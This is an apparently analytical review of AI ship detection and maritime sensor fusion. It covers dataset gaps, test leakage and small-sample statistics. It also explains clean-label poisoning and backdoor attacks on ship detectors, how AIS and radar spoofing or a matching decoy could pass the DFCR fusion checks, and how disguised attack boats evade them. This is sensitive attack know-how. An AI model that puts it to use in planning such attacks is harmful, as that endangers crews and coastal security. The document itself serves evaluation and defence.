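The remaining gaps fall mostly on vessels that do not broadcast AIS. An analyst can often see that a spot is a ship, but seldom how long it is or whether it is a fishing boat, so those labels depend heavily on AIS. A model therefore learns what fishing boats look like mainly from boats that broadcast. Paolo and colleagues note that purely automated labelling would miss vessels without AIS, yet the 554 images in their training set have only automated labels. Ordinary training treats an unlabelled ship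 as water, so a detector may learn to ignore some of the dark vessels it is meant to find.

### What the public datasets contain

The table compares seven well-known public datasets. The first four contain camera images, and the last two, ShipsEar and DeepShip, contain underwater ship noise.

| Dataset | Size | Sensor and viewpoint | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShips (2018) | 40,007 labelled ships | Cameras on shore | Six classes, mostly merchant ships |
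| Singapore Maritime Dataset (2017) | 16,000 labelled frames | Cameras on shore and on a boat | One region; most labels in one class |
| MODS (2021) | 8,175 labelled frames | Cameras on a USV | Meant only for testing; three broad object classes |
| LaRS (2023) | 4,006 labelled frames | Mostly cameras on boats | Does not separate types of ship |
| xView3-SAR (2022) | 991 images, 243,018 labelled objects | Radar satellites | Only European and West African waters |
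| ShipsEar (2016) | 90 recordings | Hydrophones off Spain's Atlantic coast | 11 vessel types, with few recordings of each |
| DeepShip (2021) | About 47 hours, 265 ships | Hydrophones off western Canada | Four civilian classes; one area |

None of the seven datasets has a class for warships or USVs. The regions they cover are also a poor match for the places where dark vessels are common. Paolo and colleagues needed AIS data for labelling, so they chose areas with good AIS coverage, which ruled out much of Asia.

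The number of frames in a dataset can be a misleading measure of its variety. At 30 frames a second, the 16,000 frames of the Singapore dataset amount to about nine minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. LaRS has a quarter as many labelled frames, but they come from many more places and conditions.

This variety matters because of *domain shift*, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those it meets in use. Žust and colleagues measured the effect by training the same network on several datasets and testing each version on LaRS. In their results, precision is the share of reported obstacles that were real, recall is the share of real obstacles that the network found, and F1 combines the two:

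F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaSTr1325 (1,325 sea images) | 28.2% | 69.9% | 40.2% |
| MaSTr1478 (the same plus 153 inland images) | 52.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| MaSTr1478 and ROSEBUD (549 river images) | 55.0% | 67.5% | 60.6% |
| LaRS | 67.6% | 80.4% | 73.4% |

The network trained only on sea images still found most obstacles, but more than 70% of the obstacles it reported weren't real. Adding 153 images of inland waters with strong reflections nearly doubled its precision, so a few images of the right kind can help a lot. The true gap between the old and new training data may be larger than the table shows. A third of the LaRS frames come from MaSTr1325, and if any of them are in the test set, the networks trained on the older data were tested on images already used to train them.

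### Weakest on the vessels that matter most

A shortage of training data does the most harm in the classes of vessel that an enemy or a smuggler would choose. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, trained a detector on about 178,000 labelled objects from the Singapore dataset. About 71% of these were labelled "vessel/ship" and 2% were kayaks. The detector found 94% of vessels and ships in its test but only 47% of kayaks. Kayaks are also small, so the shortage of examples may not be the only cause of the difference.

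The models tested on LaRS had similar trouble. The best model of one type often labelled objects from rarer classes as ordinary boats or ships, and it missed many swimmers and buoys. Its recognition score for moving obstacles was just under 30%, but rose to about 45% when the researchers ignored classification mistakes. An obstacle's class matters little for avoiding a collision, but it may be the most important factor in deciding whether an approaching boat is a threat.

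Detection accuracy depends on a vessel's position as well as its type. In the competition that Paolo and colleagues organised, the winning model had an F1 score of 77% overall but only 53% within two kilometres of the shore, a zone that smugglers must cross to land cargo. Rocks and piers there return strong echoes, as vessels do.

A detector can only label objects with the classes it has learned. One trained on SeaShips, which has six civilian classes, will either label a frigate as one of those classes or report nothing. It could therefore label the frigate a "container ship" with high confidence because of its training data, even without an attack.

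### When the test resembles the training data

Sailboats were the rarest class in Lee and Lee's data, with 1,926 labels, yet the detector found every sailboat in the test. One possible explanation is *test-set leakage*, where test images are nearly identical to training images. The detector may then be recognising specific boats and scenes from training, so its score is weak evidence of how well it detects boats it has never seen.

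Leakage is very easy with video because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A ship moving at 12 knots, for example, travels only about 20 centimetres between frames. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and the rest to testing, about 96% of the test frames will have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. In *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025) split frames from an improved version of the Singapore dataset 80:20, keeping the classes in proportion, and their detector found 99.8% of the sailboats. They took frames at intervals, which reduces the problem, but a split by frame can still put the same boat in both sets.

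Žust and colleagues avoided this by putting all frames from a sequence in the same set. They also kept the test labels private and set up a server to score other researchers' models, so nobody can tune a model to them. The same ship could still appear in two sequences.

Sonar researchers often cut recordings into pieces a few seconds long. If pieces of one recording are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising that ship's engine, or even the background noise on that day. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all recordings of a ship in the same set, but small datasets then leave little to test on. ShipsEar averages only seven or eight recordings per vessel type, so a fair test might include one or two of each.

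### What 33 attempts can show

Maritime security experiments are often small too, including a 2026 study of disguised USVs that used a small set of images. Take an attack that succeeds in 6 of 33 attempts. The observed rate is 18%, but another 33 attempts would probably give a different number. A *confidence interval* shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

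(p + z²/2n ± z·√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.182 and n = 33, the interval is 0.215 ± 0.129, so the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 34%.

Comparing results with and without a defence is even harder. If a defence reduced the successes from 6 to 3, the new interval would run from about 3% to 24%. This overlaps so much with the original interval that the defence might have halved the success rate or done nothing. With ten times as many attempts and the same success rate, the original interval would narrow to 14–23%.

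The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which video frames are not. If the 33 images showed only 11 separate situations and the attack succeeded in two of them, the interval would be roughly 5% to 48%. Even an attack that fails all 33 times could have a true success rate of almost 9%.

### Relying on other people's data and models

A developer with too few images usually starts from a model someone else has trained and adds whatever data is available. The team behind the USV collision in Plymouth, for example, used a pre-trained YOLOv8 model along with images the developers had taken themselves or collected automatically from the web. Walter and colleagues thought sabotage less likely because no outside company had labelled the images, but they didn't rule it out.

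They then planted the backdoor themselves, using malware that altered stored training data and changed the labels. They point out that an attacker who can also alter the test data may be able to make the model's test scores look normal. They also cite evidence that further training on clean images does not always remove a backdoor from a pre-trained model, so a developer who downloads a compromised model and adapts it to ships may still have the backdoor.

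An attacker could use each kind of outside help to plant a backdoor. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* reports successful backdoors through outsourced data, outsourced training and pre-trained models. The backdoored detectors stopped marking a person near a particular item, such as an ordinary T-shirt. The study did not involve ships, but its detectors included models from the YOLO family, which maritime developers use.

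*AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on military detectors, notes that thorough testing would reveal a class that always fails, which gives an attacker a reason to make the detector fail only when a trigger is present.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

The Plymouth attack changed labels, so a person who compared the images with their labels might have noticed it. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker alters some of the images but leaves every label correct. For detectors, *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) requires that the files listing the objects stay unchanged and that the number of visible objects still match the list. Its attacks aim to make the detector either miss an object or report one that isn't there.

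Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs!*, introduced a method that explains how a correctly labelled image can do harm. Suppose an attacker wants a network to take a certain boat for a ferry. The attacker starts with a picture of a ferry, b, and a picture of the boat, t, and looks for the poisoned image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²

Here f turns an image into *features*, the numbers that the network uses to make its decision. The first term makes the poisoned image's features resemble the boat's, and the second keeps the image looking like the ferry to a person. β sets the balance between the two terms.

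In a toy network with two features, the boat might be at (8, 3) and most ferries near (2, 6). The poisoned picture looks like a ferry and is correctly labelled "ferry", but its features are (7.9, 3.1). To fit that label, the retrained network has to classify the area around (7.9, 3.1) as ferry, including the point where the boat is. Real networks use hundreds of features or more, so the boundary can shift around this one boat while the network still recognises most others.

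Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poisoned image when the victim adapted a pre-trained network, and about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. Adapting a pre-trained network leaves the feature extractor f fixed, so the poisoned image stays close to its target in feature space, whereas full training changes f and can separate them. The attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's systems, because a program that collects training images from the web may pick up poisoned ones.

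### Poisoning tests on ship detectors

Lee and Lee applied clean-label poisoning to a ship detector. In their scenario, pirates film an approach in advance, make poisoned images from the footage and publish them as a new dataset. A developer trains a collision-avoidance system on it, and the system later identifies the pirates' boat as a ferry. In tests on two videos, the detector misclassified all 168 frames of one and none of the 528 frames of the other, though it missed the object in two of those 528.

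All 168 frames came from a single video, so the result is closer to one successful attack than to 168. The harm would also depend on how the ship uses the label. Many collision-avoidance systems would steer clear of a ferry as well as a small boat, so the pirates would benefit mainly if the software warned the crew only about small boats.

Ingle and colleagues used a similar method and limited the change to about 2% of the brightness range, too little for them to see in the finished images. The detector's accuracy on rafts fell from 88.6% to 64.3% because it mistook more than a third of them for boats. Its accuracy on boats, kayaks and ferries changed by no more than two percentage points, so a developer who checked only the overall score could easily miss the damage. These figures are weak evidence because the paper's own list of dataset classes does not include "raft".

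Research outside shipping gives a clearer idea of how many images an attacker has to poison. *CIS-BA* (2025) planted a backdoor in a YOLOv3 detector, triggered by a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned images until that share reached about 0.9%, then levelled off, while normal detection stayed stable. Walter and colleagues cite an estimate that a targeted attack requires poisoning less than 0.1% of the images.

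Such attacks may require fewer poisoned images when the dataset is small. LaRS has about 2,600 training frames, so 0.9% would be 23 images. But a percentage from one dataset may not hold for another. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) varied the size of the dataset and the number of poisoned images together. As the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 100, the success rate of the Poison Frogs method rose from 46% to 72%, while that of another method fell from 100% to 82%.

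The same study found that poisoning attacks are highly specific to the picture they target and may fail if the object appears in slightly different surroundings. At sea, the light, waves and viewing angle change constantly, so an attack by pirates might work only if their boat looked much as it did in the footage they had used. A backdoor with a large, bright trigger is probably more reliable, as the Plymouth trial suggests, but the trigger is also easier to see.

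To make tampering harder, Walter and colleagues recommend that developers restrict access to the data and store a digital fingerprint of each file, which reveals later changes. A fingerprint doesn't help if the image was already poisoned when it arrived, and checking labels won't catch clean-label poisoning because the labels are correct. *AutoDetect* proposes using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to find poisoned ones. The method focuses on visible patches, so it offers little assurance against changes too small to see.

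### Synthetic images

A simulator can show a warship in fog at night from any angle, label it without error, and produce thousands of examples of a boat that nobody has photographed. But it can't supply knowledge that its makers lack. A simulated submarine sounds right only if the navy already knows what the real one sounds like. A detector trained on simulated data may also learn the simulator's artifacts, such as water that is too clean or edges that are too sharp.

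A more modest approach is to alter real images. All the top entries in the competition run by Paolo and colleagues did this, for example by changing contrast or adding noise that imitates the grain of SAR images. They did far better than the organisers' simple model, but they also used different networks and training methods, so the results don't show how much the altered images contributed. Altering images also can't add vessel types that are missing from the original data, such as frigates in a set of trawler images.

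For rare events, *AI in maritime security* describes a method called SMOTE, which creates new examples by mixing existing ones:

x_new = x₁ + λ·(x₂ − x₁)

λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one known smuggler waited offshore for two hours at 4 knots and another for four hours at 8 knots, a λ of 0.5 gives a third who waited for three hours at 6 knots. This helps a model to take rare cases seriously, but every new case lies between two old ones. A smuggler who invents a new method is still missing from the data.

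Whatever the method, a navy needs some real recordings to check whether it worked, because a detector that scores 95% on simulated frigates may do much worse on real ones.

### Pre-trained models and unlabelled data

Starting from a general model is the remedy with the clearest benefit. It worked well for NavEYE's detector, and Ingle and colleagues report that using a pre-trained model cut their training time by about 40%. But a network learns little about sonar from photographs of cars and dogs, and the general model brings its own risks. In the *Poison Frogs!* experiments, one poisoned image was enough when an existing model was adapted by retraining only its final layer, compared with about 50 when the whole network was trained. This suggests that adapting an existing model can make poisoning considerably easier.

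Unlabelled recordings are much cheaper than labelled ones. A developer can hide part of each image, train a network to fill it in, and then train the network further on a small labelled set of ship images. Autoencoders also use unlabelled data. They learn to rebuild normal ship tracks, so a track they rebuild badly may be unusual. *AI in maritime security* recommends them when labelled anomalies are scarce. However, they can flag harmless ships that behave unusually, and they will miss hostile ships that behave normally.

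Some evidence suggests that unlabelled images help even without further training. Each labelled frame in LaRS comes with the nine unlabelled frames before it. A network that used these extra frames had an F1 score of 62.1%, compared with 61.6% for a version that used single frames. The gain was larger at night, when a sequence of frames may help separate a dim boat from a reflection.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* could help detect dark vessels. It treats the known ships as certain and everything else as undecided, so an unlabelled bright spot no longer counts as water. Paolo and colleagues list it as a direction for future work. When unlabelled data is collected on a large scale, nobody looks at most of it, which makes it easier for an attacker to plant poisoned images.

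### Sharing between navies

Allied navies together have recordings that no single navy could collect. The xView3-SAR competition shows that defence organisations can share some data. The US Defense Innovation Unit ran it with the non-profit Global Fishing Watch, more than 2,000 people took part, and the organisers published the five best models. But recordings of an ally's submarine are harder to share than the competition's images of fishing boats, which came from a public satellite. Even a recording of an enemy's submarine can reveal where the listener was and how good its hydrophones are.

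*Federated learning* is a possible compromise. Each navy trains a copy of a common model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the model, which the partners then average. Each navy keeps its own recordings, although the changes can still reveal something about them. One compromised partner could also poison the common model, and the others would find this hard to detect because they can't see that partner's data. Walter and colleagues cite several studies of attacks on this kind of decentralised training. A common model would also give every partner the same weaknesses, so an attack built on a copy of it would probably work against all of them.

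Navies could share tests instead of training data. The organisers of the xView3 competition kept 237 images secret and ran the competitors' models on them. An ally with rare recordings could test its partners' models in the same way and return only the scores. This wouldn't add to anyone's training data, but it could reveal that a detector fails on a certain type of boat before an enemy finds out. The partners would have to hand over working models, and even the scores would show which vessels each navy can't recognise.

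## Does combining several sensors stop attacks?

Combining sensors works well against an attacker who deceives only one of them, provided the software treats disagreement between sensors as a warning. It is much less effective when false contacts on different sensors are consistent with each other, and it can make a system discount real small boats. In the most detailed maritime test, from the University of Plymouth, the system gave a score of zero to every false contact that appeared alone, but still gave high scores to many when three or five appeared at once.

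### Why several sensors should be harder to fool

AIS, radar and cameras have different weaknesses. A false AIS message produces no radar echo, and a pattern painted on a ship to fool cameras doesn't change its AIS broadcast. To fake a tanker convincingly, an attacker would need an AIS message, a radar echo and a camera image that agree on its position and size. If the attacker had a 20% chance of deceiving each sensor, and the three attempts were independent, the chance of deceiving all three would be 0.8%.

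This argument assumes that the software checks whether the sensors disagree. Many developers build fusion software to get a more accurate position from sensors that aren't under attack, so it averages their readings. In the NavEYE system, for example, Liu and colleagues weight each sensor by its expected error, and their settings correspond to about 11 metres for AIS and at least a kilometre for radar. AIS therefore gets more than 99.98% of the weight, even at close range.

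If a false AIS report places a ship 1 kilometre north of where radar detects it, the gap is small enough for NavEYE to treat the two positions as the same ship. Averaging them moves the false position only about 12 centimetres towards the radar echo. The operator then sees a position that both sensors appear to support, although the radar contradicts it.

NavEYE also smooths a ship's track when AIS or radar drops out, so that the ship doesn't appear to jump. This makes the display easier to read, but it may also hide sudden jumps, which are one of the clearest signs of spoofing.

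The stage at which a system combines its data also matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which joins raw data, from feature-level fusion, which joins partly processed data, and decision-level fusion, which joins each sensor's conclusions. Disagreement between sensors is easiest to find at the decision level, because their conclusions are still separate and can be compared. A network that merges the data earlier has to learn how to resolve conflicts, and its developers may not know what it learned.

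### A system that checks sensors against each other

In May 2025, Walter and colleagues published Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), a decision-level system meant to help a remote operator judge which contacts to trust. Three small YOLOv8 models, each trained for its own task, detect contacts in the AIS display, the radar display and the camera image. The system then uses three checks to adjust each contact's confidence score.

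The *multisensor check* asks whether the other sensors have detected a matching object where they should have. The *position check* asks whether the matching contacts are in compatible places. This requires converting a position on the radar display into a position in the camera image, which the system does with a *homography*, a formula that maps one flat surface onto another:

x′ = (h₁₁x + h₁₂y + h₁₃) / (h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃)

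Here x and y are the coordinates of a contact on the radar display, x′ is its horizontal position in the image, and the h values describe how the two views relate. A similar formula gives the vertical position. The mapping is imprecise, so the system allows for a spread of likely positions around each contact.

A camera near the water can check direction much better than distance. NavEYE's camera is 12.5 metres above the sea. If we assume it points level, the waterline of a ship 2 kilometres away is only about 10 pixels below the horizon. If the boat pitches by a tenth of a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the ship could seem to be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.8 kilometres away. A phantom placed in the same direction as a real boat might therefore pass the position check even if its distance is badly wrong.

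The *metadata check* compares the ship's size in its AIS data with the size of its radar echo. A support vector machine, a simple trained classifier, labels the pair plausible or implausible. The researchers added this check because a false AIS message combined with a well-placed buoy could fool a more basic fusion system. The buoy produces a real radar echo, but one that should be too small for a tanker.

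Each check then raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount:

new score = min(max(old score + δ·s, 0), 1)

The developer chooses δ for each check, and s is +1 if the contact passes and −1 if it fails. The rest of the formula keeps the score between 0 and 1, which is called clamping.

Clamping the score after every check makes the final score depend on the order of the checks. With a starting score of 0.8 and steps of 0.3, a contact that passes two checks and then fails one ends at 0.7. If it fails first and then passes two, it ends at 1.0. The paper also gives a version of the formula that clamps only once, at the end, which would give 1.0 in both cases.

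### What the four experiments found

The researchers tested DFCR on scenes recorded by the USV *Bauza* off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. They compared its mean squared error with that of the same detectors without the checks. A real contact should score 1 and a false one 0, so a false contact that scores 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49. The table also gives average scores, calculated from the paper's mean absolute errors.

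| Test | Error without checks | Error with DFCR | Best other defence | Average score, without checks → DFCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scenes (real contacts) | 0.17 | 0.12 | Not tested | 0.62 → 0.75 |
| Altered images (false contacts) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| Camera patches (false contacts) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| One spoofed contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.71 → 0.00 |
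| Three spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | Not tested | 0.80 → 0.69 |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | Not tested | 0.78 → 0.64 |

The clean test covered 300 scenes. Real contacts scored higher on average because the sensors often confirmed one another, but the scores also became more spread out. The best and worst scores differed by 0.77, so at least one real contact must have scored 0.23 or lower, which is below the 0.3 at which these detectors normally report an object. The checks therefore lowered the scores of some real contacts even though the average rose.

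In the second experiment, an evolutionary search altered the pixels of 100 scenes until the detectors reported AIS and radar contacts that did not exist. DFCR cut the error by 35%, but the false contacts still scored 0.54 on average, well above the reporting threshold. JPEG compression did better on average, although its results varied more from scene to scene. The search optimized for high AIS and radar scores together, which may have made DFCR less effective because two false contacts in matching places can confirm each other.

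The patch results are much more impressive. The attackers had full knowledge of the camera detector and made it report objects that weren't there, yet DFCR reduced every score to zero. Adding 197 patches to the detector's training data barely helped by comparison. DFCR probably succeeded because neither AIS nor radar showed anything at those positions. Fusion should stop attacks like this, which only target the camera detector.

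The spoofing experiment added false AIS and radar contacts to the displays, with 100 examples for each number of contacts. The perfect result with one false contact follows almost directly from the scoring rule, because there was nothing to confirm that contact. With three, the error was only 20% lower than without DFCR, and with five it was 29% lower. Walter and colleagues argue that more contacts give the system more information. This fits the improvement from three contacts to five, but not the much larger decline from one to three. A more likely explanation for the decline is that some of the false contacts happened to match each other.

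The paper's headline figure of up to a 100% reduction for spoofing is therefore correct only for the easiest case. Its very small p-values show that DFCR's scores differed from the original ones, but they don't measure whether the difference was large enough to be useful. All the scenes came from one boat in one stretch of water.

DFCR took 0.28 seconds to process a scene on a powerful laptop, compared with 0.10 seconds for the detectors alone. That is fast enough for most ships, which move only a few metres in that time, but DFCR could be too slow on a small boat with a weaker computer.

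### A phantom ship and a real kayak

Penalising contacts that only one sensor has detected also penalises real boats. Suppose every contact starts at 0.6 and each check is worth 0.2. An attacker invents a cargo ship on AIS. Radar and the camera show nothing there, so the phantom fails all three checks:

0.6 → 0.4 → 0.2 → 0

Suppose the camera detects a real kayak that has no AIS and that radar doesn't pick out from the waves. If the system treats each missing match as a failure, the kayak's score also falls from 0.6 to zero. The score of a real cargo ship that all three sensors detect rises to 1.0.

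The steps in the experiments must have been larger than this, or the system must have discarded unconfirmed contacts outright, because the single spoofed contacts all ended at zero even though at least one started above 0.7. A real kayak with a camera score of 0.7 would also have ended at zero if it had failed the same checks.

Walter and colleagues intended the multisensor check to penalise a missing match only where a match should exist. But their published scoring rule allows only a pass or a fail, so it cannot record that radar would probably have missed the object anyway. Adding a third outcome that leaves the score unchanged would avoid penalising the kayak, but attackers could then invent small boats, which nobody expects radar to confirm, instead of cargo ships.

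A better rule would ask how surprising the missing echo is:

new odds = old odds × P(no echo if the vessel is real) / P(no echo if it is false)

The starting score of 0.6, treated as a probability, gives odds of 1.5. This example assumes that radar misses 1% of real cargo ships and 80% of real kayaks at this distance, and shows nothing 99% of the time where there is no vessel. The missing echo then cuts the probability that the cargo ship is real to 1.5%, but cuts the kayak's only to 55%. The software that matches satellite images with AIS tracks already uses a similar factor for the chance of detecting a ship of a given size. These probabilities are hard to estimate for each type of boat and state of the sea because recordings of small boats in bad weather are scarce.

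The right response to a low score also depends on the decision being made. An analyst looking for warships can safely ignore a doubtful contact more often than a USV that might hit it. DFCR avoids part of this problem by showing the score to an operator instead of deleting the contact. But if the link fails and software takes over, a rule that ignores contacts below 0.3 would steer the boat towards the kayak.

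The same weakness could help an attacker who wants to hide. A smuggler could switch off a boat's AIS and use a patch to hide it from the camera. Radar would still detect the boat, but without an AIS report or camera image to support the echo, the checks could reduce the boat's score to zero even though the radar was working correctly. None of the four experiments tested hiding, because all the attacks tried to create false contacts.

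### When a network learns to combine sensors

DFCR's rules are at least easy to inspect, but many newer systems use a neural network to combine sensor data. The best tests of these systems under attack come from research on self-driving cars. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on recorded street scenes, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They disturbed only one sensor at a time, either the camera or the radar.

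Even simple blur in the camera image made the results much worse, and the undisturbed radar data didn't make up for it. The weakest vertical motion blur reduced the two detectors' precision scores by 14% and 20%, and the strongest reduced both by about 25%. One distance model's average error more than tripled under the weakest blur and rose to about five times its normal value as the blur got stronger.

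Attacks on the radar had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the detectors' precision by about 3%. Adding one false point for every two real ones lowered it by 2% and 7%.

This apparent robustness partly reflects how little these models use radar. They typically propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. False radar points therefore do little harm, but the radar also can't reveal an object the camera has missed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fusion by itself doesn't guarantee robustness, and recommend that systems estimate each sensor's reliability and check the sensors against each other.

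These numbers don't apply directly to ships. Car radars return only a few scattered points, while a ship's radar covers many miles and is often the main sensor. A maritime model could easily have the opposite bias and follow radar or AIS too closely. But a developer could easily repeat the test at sea by disturbing one sensor at a time and seeing how much the combined result changes.

### When two sensors agree on something false

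Checking whether two sensors disagree won't detect an attack that makes them agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted false cars and pedestrians into the camera images and lidar data from 400 recorded street scenes. Each pair of false signals showed an object in the same place, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. The perception system accepted 342 of the 400 false objects (85.5%), and it accepted cars slightly more often than pedestrians.

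The researchers edited recorded data, so the 85.5% success rate applies only if an attacker has already deceived both sensors. Doing that on a road would require two devices that stay aligned while the car moves, which the researchers left to future work. The figure also doesn't show how much the false image contributed, because the system's core detector, PointPillars, was originally a lidar model.

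An attacker sometimes needs only one device to attack a system that combines sensors. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a single physical object that researchers designed to attack a car's camera, lidar and radar at once. It also describes false lidar signals that defeated all eight perception systems tested, including some that combined lidar with a camera.

Researchers have studied attacks on sensor fusion far less than attacks on single sensors. Of the 48 studies that *SoK* reviews, only seven targeted fusion, and three of those manipulated just one sensor. Sixteen studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they had demonstrated.

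At sea, a coordinated attack can be much simpler than aligning two lasers, because any floating object returns a real radar echo. DFCR's size check is meant to catch a false tanker paired with a buoy, but it depends on how well the radar measures size. At three nautical miles, a radar that only just meets the IMO standard can't separate objects less than about 240 metres apart, so a buoy's echo could look nearly as wide as a tanker is long. A corner reflector on the buoy would also make the echo stronger. Many radars have finer resolution, and the check should improve as the contact gets closer.

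Walter and colleagues argue that an attacker would gain little practical benefit from using a decoy as large as the false ship. This is reasonable if the attacker is inventing a tanker, but not if the attacker already has one. A sanctioned tanker that broadcasts its true position under the identity of a scrapped tanker of the same size has the right echo and appearance. It would pass all three checks, and its score would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. The score would correctly indicate that a large ship is there, but an operator might also take it as confirmation of the ship's name.

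The growing use of AIS to label camera images could encourage this mistake. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of restricted visibility that this fusion has spread from ships to coastal surveillance and drones. The system puts a ship's reported name next to its picture, but a matching position doesn't prove that the name is correct.

### Is radar hard to fake?

DFCR's results against spoofing depend on an assumption, stated openly by Walter and colleagues, that false radar contacts are very difficult to produce. This is true for some attacks, such as a smuggler trying to make a 200-metre ship appear on a coast guard's radar and follow a believable course for an hour. The assumption is much weaker for small contacts, which need only a towed reflector, and for attacks where a false echo only has to last long enough to cause a wrong turn.

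Combining sensors can fail if an attacker gets into the bridge network. In laboratory trials by Longo and colleagues, malware put false ships on a commercial radar display and sent matching AIS reports. In principle, that attack could pass all of DFCR's checks between AIS and radar, including the size check, because the attacker controls both the echo and the reported length. Only the camera would show that the ships weren't there. The researchers don't expect the weakness to disappear soon, because ships can stay in service for up to 40 years and replacing their navigation systems is expensive.

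Finding the false contact might not reveal who caused it. The review *Maritime Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a proposed attack in which malware makes its interference look like radar jamming from another ship. A crew that noticed its sensors disagreed could still blame the wrong ship.

### Sensors that fail together

The 0.8% estimate of an attacker's chance of success assumes that the sensors fail independently. If there is also a 5% chance that a single action deceives all three, the total rises to nearly 6%, about seven times as high. Making each sensor individually harder to deceive would hardly reduce that total.

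Satellite navigation is the most important shared weakness. AIS position reports depend on it, and a fusion system also needs its own ship's position to place radar and camera contacts on a map. If counterfeit signals shift that ship's calculated position by 3 kilometres but don't affect other ships, all its radar contacts shift on the map too and no longer match the AIS reports. A system that judges each contact separately might then flag every nearby ship as suspicious, even though the error comes from its own receiver.

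The error is even harder to notice if spoofing shifts the reported position of every ship in the area by the same distance in the same direction. The AIS reports and the radar contacts then shift together, so their relative positions still agree. But real spoofing often makes many receivers report nearly the same position, which is easier to detect because radar still shows the ships spread out.

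Radar and cameras are more useful here because both measure other ships' positions relative to the ship carrying them. If radar and cameras agree but AIS differs from both by the same amount for every ship, the software should first check for an error in its own ship's position. DFCR's published rule scores contacts one at a time and does not test for an offset shared across them.

Sensors can also share a weakness in timing. If a system takes its clock from satellite signals, an error in those signals could lead it to combine an AIS report with a radar echo from a minute earlier. A ship at 12 knots moves 370 metres in that time, so the two sensors would seem to disagree even if both were accurate.

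DFCR combines the AIS, radar and camera views into one picture before its three detectors examine it, so an attacker who can alter that picture can affect all three detectors. The detectors also share an architecture, which may make an attack on one more likely to work on the others. Weather can help an attacker too, because on a foggy night the camera can't contradict a false contact on AIS and radar.

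*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains that, for cars that exchange radio messages, comparing a message with a car's own sensors works only if the attacker can't falsify both. It suggests either sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in different ways, or hardware that proves a reading hasn't been altered. On a ship, the hardware would help against malware on the network, but not against a floating reflector or counterfeit satellite signals, because the sensor would be accurately reporting a false signal.

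Radar and a nautical chart can give a ship a position that doesn't depend on satellites at all. Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, compare the shoreline on radar with the shoreline on the chart. For each radar point, their software measures the distance D to the nearest charted shore and calculates how well the point fits. In simplified form, this is

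fit = a·exp(−D²/2σ²) + b

Here σ is the expected error, a sets the weight of a good match, and b allows for echoes that don't come from the shore. The software multiplies the values for all the points and searches for the ship's position and heading that give the highest product. With σ at 50 metres, a satellite position that is 300 metres wrong can put radar points 300 metres from the charted shore, where the first term is almost zero. The search then moves the estimated position back 300 metres, which lines up the radar points with the charted shore. A second step refines the position using buoys and beacons.

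The researchers tested this method by adding simulated spoofing to data from sea trials in Denmark's South Funen Archipelago. They report that it identified the attack in time. Unlike the yacht experiment's comparison with heading and speed, the method doesn't require an estimate of how much of a slow drift comes from the current.

Checking a ship's position by matching its radar picture to a chart requires a coast with a distinctive shape. Along a straight shore, the position could be wrong by hundreds of metres parallel to the land and the radar picture would fit the chart just as well, unless there were buoys in range. In the open ocean there is nothing to match. The method protects against false satellite signals but not against malware on the bridge, because an attacker who can alter the radar data could also move the coastline on the display.

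## Can a disguised boat pass as harmless traffic?

A disguised boat can probably pass as harmless if a port only checks that its radar and cameras agree. An explosive boat that looks like a fishing boat produces a real radar echo and a real camera image, so the two sensors agree. The boat's movement may still reveal it. In simulated attacks, a check on how fast boats were closing on their target flagged about 95% of direct approaches, while a speed limit missed most of them. Together, the two checks also flagged one in eight harmless pleasure boats, and nobody has yet tried them on a real disguised boat.

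### When the sensors agree

A port can use a *presence check*, which raises an alarm when radar tracks a boat that the camera has not detected. It catches camera failures and boats that use an adversarial patch to avoid detection. It misses a disguised boat that the camera detects and labels "fishing boat", because both sensors have detected a boat and the check doesn't test whether that boat is harmless.

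AIS helps little here, because many harmless small boats don't carry it either.

The presence check also needs a radar track. Cook (2026) notes in *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO’s doorstep, official says* that attack boats travel very low in the water and often blend in with other radar signatures. If both radar and the camera miss such a boat, the check has nothing to compare.

### Skiffs, dummies and low black hulls

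The clearest cases of disguise come from the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi movement has used converted patrol boats, purpose-built hulls and fishing skiffs, according to Covert Shores' *Houthi's Blowfish*. Fishermen throughout the region use the same skiffs. In March 2020, four uncrewed skiffs of this type were used in an attempted attack on an oil tanker about 80 nautical miles off Yemen.

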